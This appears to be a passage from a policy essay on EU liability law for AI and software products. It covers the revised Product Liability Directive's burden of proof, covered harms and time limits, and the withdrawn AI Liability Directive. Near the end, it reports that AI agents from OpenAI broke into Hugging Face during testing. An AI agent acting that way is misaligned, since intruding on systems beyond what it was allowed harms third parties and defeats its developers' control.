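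The minority position dates from the day of the committee vote and was strongest against the text adopted that day. Showing that a defect is possible is easy, so under that wording a company could have had to disprove little more than a suspicion. The final law requires the patient to provide evidence that points towards a defect, and Article 10(1) keeps the general burden of proof on her. In the recitals, the legislators explain the "likely" threshold as a way of "avoiding a reversal of the burden of proof". That phrase matches what Arimont and Botoş had written, but it came from the Commission's proposal. Parliament's committees deleted the recital containing it, while the Council kept the phrase in its own version.

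This reply is convincing about the law as a whole, but the critics were right that the company has to disprove the point in a case where the presumption applies. Whether that is unfair depends on who should bear the loss when neither side can explain what a product did. Unlike the patient, the company chose to sell an app that it could not fully explain, and it can test the app on thousands of patients' data before release.

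In the S&D Group's *New liability rules for defective products fit for digital age*, Leitão-Marques argued that proving a defect in complex software or AI would be impossible in practice, because an average consumer cannot be expected to know as much as an IT specialist. She credited her group with securing easier proof in such cases. Her argument supports disclosure and some kind of presumption, but it does not by itself justify a threshold of "possible" rather than "likely". A stronger reason for the lower threshold is that even likelihood can be impossible to prove. A patient who received one wrong dose, has no similar complaints to cite and faces a model that no expert can interpret may be unable to raise the probability of a defect from 30% to 60%, even if the app was defective.

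The committees cited the Commission's impact assessment, which attributed 53% of rejected claims under the 1985 directive to problems with proving the defect or its link to the damage. They also cited an earlier Commission evaluation, which found that about 60% of claims between 2000 and 2016 succeeded. If both figures described the same set of claims, roughly one claim in five would have failed because of problems with proof. However, the success rate comes from a period before AI products were common, and neither figure includes people who never claimed because they expected to lose. The legislators left both figures out of the final recitals.

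Andreas Schwab's point that producers are already liable without fault has some weight, and the recitals give a similar reason for normally requiring the claimant to prove her case. But not having to prove carelessness does not help her prove that the app was defective, which is where a claim about an opaque model is most likely to fail. The argument is also Schwab's own, since the statement that Arimont and Botoş signed does not present no-fault liability as a reason to limit the producer's burden of proof.

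## Which harm is covered, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A victim who proves a defect can be compensated only if the law covers the kind of harm she suffered. The revised directive covers harm to people, property and data. In their explanatory statement to the European Parliament's committee report, Arimont and Botoş supported compensation for physical injury and damaged property but were reluctant to go much further. The committees overruled them on psychological harm and lost data, and on both points the final law is more favourable to victims than the committees' position.

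| | Commission's proposal | Co-rapporteurs' statement | Committees | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological illness | Yes | Member states may choose | Yes, if serious and confirmed by a court's expert | Yes, if medically certified |
| Lost data | Yes, unless used only for work | No | Yes, above €1,000 and unless used for work | Yes, unless used for work |
| Time limit for injuries that emerge slowly | 15 years | Not mentioned | 30 years | 25 years |

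### Injury and property

Suppose faulty charging software makes a robot vacuum cleaner's battery catch fire. Under Article 6 of the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on liability* (2024), the owner can claim for her burns, lost wages and ruined furniture, but not for the vacuum cleaner itself, for which she has to rely on her contract with the seller. If an insurer has already paid her, it can take over her claim.

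A claimant can also seek compensation for pain and suffering where national law provides for it. The Commission and the committees proposed limiting the directive to material losses and leaving national rules on other losses unchanged. The final law includes non-material losses in the right to compensation. It also forbids member states from capping what a company has to pay.

Companies cannot claim, because only a natural person (a human being) counts as injured. Even a self-employed baker can't claim for an oven she uses only for work, though she can claim for a van she uses for both deliveries and family trips. If the same fault burns her shop and her kitchen at home, she can recover only the cost of the home kitchen equipment. The committees wanted to encourage member states to compensate the smallest firms for work equipment, but the final recitals omit this.

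### Psychological harm

A passenger might come out of a self-driving car crash without physical injury, then develop post-traumatic stress disorder and be unable to work for six months. Every member state must now treat her illness as a personal injury. According to the recitals, a medical professional has to certify the illness and it has to affect her general state of health, so fright or distress short of an illness is not enough.

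Arimont and Botoş wrote only that member states "may consider" such harm a personal injury. The same passenger could then have had a claim in one country but not in another, which fits badly with the statement's aim of aligning the rules across the EU. The committees made the cover compulsory but kept a strict test in their recital. A court-appointed expert had to certify the damage, and the illness had to be too serious to resolve without treatment.

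The final recital omits the court's expert, and the illness need only be one that "could require" treatment. It keeps the condition about the victim's general state of health, which was in the co-rapporteurs' statement but not in the Commission's proposal. The co-rapporteurs therefore lost on whether states could opt out but got part of the threshold they wanted. It is unclear whether Arimont secured that wording himself, since it was also in the committees' text that he had to defend in the trilogue.

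### Lost data

The Commission proposed compensation for lost or corrupted data from the start. Arimont and Botoş objected that EU data protection laws already dealt with the problem appropriately. This was one of their weaker arguments, because those laws bind whoever processes personal data. If a faulty photo-sorting program wipes a family's hard drive, the program's maker may never have handled the photos, so data protection law may give the family no claim against the maker. Under the final recitals, the directive covers the destruction of data, while leaks and other breaches of privacy remain a matter for data protection law.

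The committees kept the Commission's idea but set a minimum of €1,000, citing the risk of too many lawsuits, and required the corruption to be irreversible. The final text includes neither condition, so a family that pays a specialist €600 to recover its photos can claim the money back. If the family has a free backup, it has usually suffered no material loss and has nothing to claim.

The floor would have mattered most in group actions. Few people would sue alone over €200, but a consumer organisation may be able to sue on behalf of everyone affected. If a faulty update wiped the files of 100,000 customers and each lost €200, the total loss would be €20 million, but under the committees' text none of them would have had a claim.

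Parliament did get narrower coverage of work files. The Commission would have excluded only data used exclusively for work, but the committees and the final law exclude any data used even partly for work. The final recitals cite the fear of excessive litigation, as the committees had done for the floor. If a freelance photographer loses family and client pictures stored on the same drive, they can claim only for the family pictures.

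### How long the right to compensation lasts

A victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, about the damage, the defect and the company that is liable. Her right to compensation also expires ten years after the product reached the market, whatever she knew, unless she has already sued. For injuries that take longer to appear, the ten-year limit becomes 25 years.

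Suppose a manufacturer sells a radiotherapy machine to a hospital in January 2027, and a software fault gives a patient too much radiation. In 2045 she develops a tumour, and her doctors trace it to the machine. Under the Commission's 15-year limit, her right to compensation would have expired in January 2042. Under the final law, she has three years from the discovery to claim, but no later than January 2052. If the tumour had appeared in 2054, she would have had a claim only under the committees' version. The period runs from the sale of the machine, so under the final law a patient treated in 2040 has only about 12 years for symptoms to appear.

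The committees would also have required a victim relying on the longer period to show that she had taken "all due care" to sue earlier, but the final article drops that condition. Parliament gave up five of the 30 years, but the co-rapporteurs do not discuss the period in their statement, so it is uncertain whether Arimont had wanted 30.

### The gaps the second law was meant to fill

Pure economic loss, infringements of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the revised directive. Pure economic loss means losing money without any injury, damaged property or lost data. If a bug causes an investment app to sell a customer's shares at the wrong price and costs him €20,000, he has to rely on other laws to claim compensation.

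So does a job applicant whom a biased AI system rejects. An employer might rank candidates with a program that has learned from old hiring decisions to mark down women who took time off to raise children. One of these women loses the chance of a job, but her health, property and files are unharmed. She can sue under national law, but she would normally have to show that someone's wrongful act caused her rejection, and the evidence is inside a system she has never seen.

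The Commission designed the AI Liability Directive for claims of this kind. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page that tracks the bill, cites a 2020 resolution in which Parliament called for strict liability (liability without fault) for operators of high-risk AI systems. Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, drafted the resolution. The Commission instead kept the requirement of fault and tried to make such cases easier to prove.

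It proposed two main tools. The first would have let a court order the disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Many recruitment systems are high-risk under the AI Act, and the applicant could have asked how the program was trained and tested. The second tool was a "presumption of causality". She would still have had to show that the employer or the supplier had breached a duty meant to protect people like her, such as a duty to check the training data for bias. If the breach was likely to have influenced the program's ranking, the court would have presumed that it had, unless the company proved otherwise.

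The proposal would also have helped companies and other organisations harmed by AI, according to Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. The revised directive leaves out this large group of victims.

The Commission's product liability bill mentioned the AI Liability Directive in a recital, as another route to compensation that would remain open. Arimont's committees deleted the reference, and the final law does not name the directive either. The deletion is poor evidence that the committees opposed the directive, because it was still only a proposal and they kept the general statement that fault-based claims would remain available. The final Article 2 also preserves such claims under national rules that implement other EU laws, which left room for a second directive.

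### How the proposal failed

Parliament suspended work on the proposal until it had finished the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024, and JURI took charge of it, with Voss as rapporteur. In September, Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other software. It also suggested replacing the directive with a regulation, which applies in every member state without national laws to implement it. Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* listed discrimination among the gaps the proposal was supposed to fill.

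When JURI discussed the proposal on 5 December 2024, its members disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules on fault at all. The IMCO committee was more hostile at its meeting on 28 January 2025. Kosma Złotowski, who was drafting IMCO's opinion and had co-signed the minority position against the product liability report, called for the proposal's rejection. Social Democrats and the radical left supported it. Voss defended it but said he would consider dropping it if it brought no added value. JURI held a hearing on 30 January, and Voss planned to present his draft report in June.

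The Commission did not wait for it and announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reported that Voss called this a "strategic mistake" and predicted a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reported that in the spring he and Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat who had helped negotiate the AI Act, asked the Commission to bring back an updated version.

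IMCO concluded in May that the law was premature and unnecessary. On 12 June, Bertuzzi and Preiss (2025) reported in *European Parliament looks set to ditch AI liability, patents bills* that Voss's own group, the EPP, would not challenge the withdrawal, which made it unlikely that Parliament would resist. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. On 3 December, JURI voted against taking the Commission to court over the withdrawal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

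### Does the EU need a second law?

Opponents thought existing law was enough. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, told IMCO there was "no known case" that current rules would not cover. She was partly right, since the rejected job applicant can already sue under national law, and EU equality law shifts part of the burden of proof to employers in discrimination cases. But the applicant first has to present facts that suggest discrimination, which is difficult if she never learns how the program ranked her. Equality law also doesn't help the investor who lost €20,000, or a shop whose AI ordering system ran up huge bills.

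Złotowski wanted to see the effects of the revised directive before adding another law. That is a reasonable approach to most legislation, but here it would mean a long wait, because the Commission's first evaluation is not due until December 2030. The evaluation may also include little about victims whom the directive does not cover.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave JURI two further reasons for withdrawing the directive in April 2025. According to Euronews (2025), she wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules, and she objected that member states implement directives in different ways. The second reason supports replacing the directive with a regulation rather than having no law, and the think tank CEPS had already called for a regulation in *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025). The first reason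 is open to an objection Benifei later made in an interview, cited in Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026), that fines under the AI Act may punish a company but do not compensate its victims.

Supporters also presented the law as good for business. Without it, fault-based claims fall under national law, as Baker McKenzie noted in January 2026, and a company selling across the EU may face 27 sets of rules. Voss's adviser Kai Zenner argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that liability rules apply only after harm occurs and so do not force companies to redesign their systems, though many companies would probably need insurance. This understates the effect. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to change its product, which is part of the purpose of liability.

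The claim about 27 sets of rules was also somewhat exaggerated. The proposal would have harmonised parts of the rules on evidence, but national law would still have decided most questions about what counts as fault and which losses a court compensates. A study Parliament published in July 2025 found that neither the revised directive nor the withdrawn proposal dealt adequately with high-risk AI. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems* reported that the study recommended a separate strict liability law, much closer to what Parliament had requested in 2020.

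Events in 2026 strengthened the case for a second law. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described a debate about who should answer for harm that AI agents cause during testing, before release. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had that summer broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The revised directive would give Hugging Face no claim, because it is a company. Even a private individual might have difficulty claiming, because the directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service. The withdrawn proposal could have helped in both situations if the victim could show fault.

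When Parliament debated AI governance on 22 October 2026, Social Democrats and Greens were still asking the Commission for a replacement for the withdrawn directive. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a law that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, accused the two groups of "screaming for more regulation" and said the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela replied that the Commission had supported the proposal but that national governments had been very reluctant, as Soares reported. He said the AI Act and the revised directive already covered some aspects of liability.

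### Arimont's position on the proposal

Arimont's view of the AI Liability Directive is not established. He was a member of JURI throughout the debate, but no public statement by him on the proposal has been found in English, German or French. His vote on the court challenge in December 2025 is also unknown. The statement he signed with Botoş does not mention the proposal. On 13 March 2024, the day after the vote on product liability, he presented the AI Act in the EPP Group's *Pascal Arimont over Artificiële Intelligentie* (2024) as the first specific legal framework for AI on any continent. His support for the AI Act does not show what he thought of the AI Liability Directive, since Virkkunen and Kokalari both cited the AI Act to argue against further rules.

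Arimont's party membership doesn't reveal his position either. Voss and Kokalari both belong to the EPP and both voted with him for the product liability report in 2023, but Voss fought for the proposal and Kokalari opposed new rules. Arimont's known opinions could also support either side. He warned against "overburdening" companies, so he might well have found a second liability law excessive. But he and Botoş also wanted common rules and legal certainty across the EU, and Voss defended the proposal on much the same grounds.
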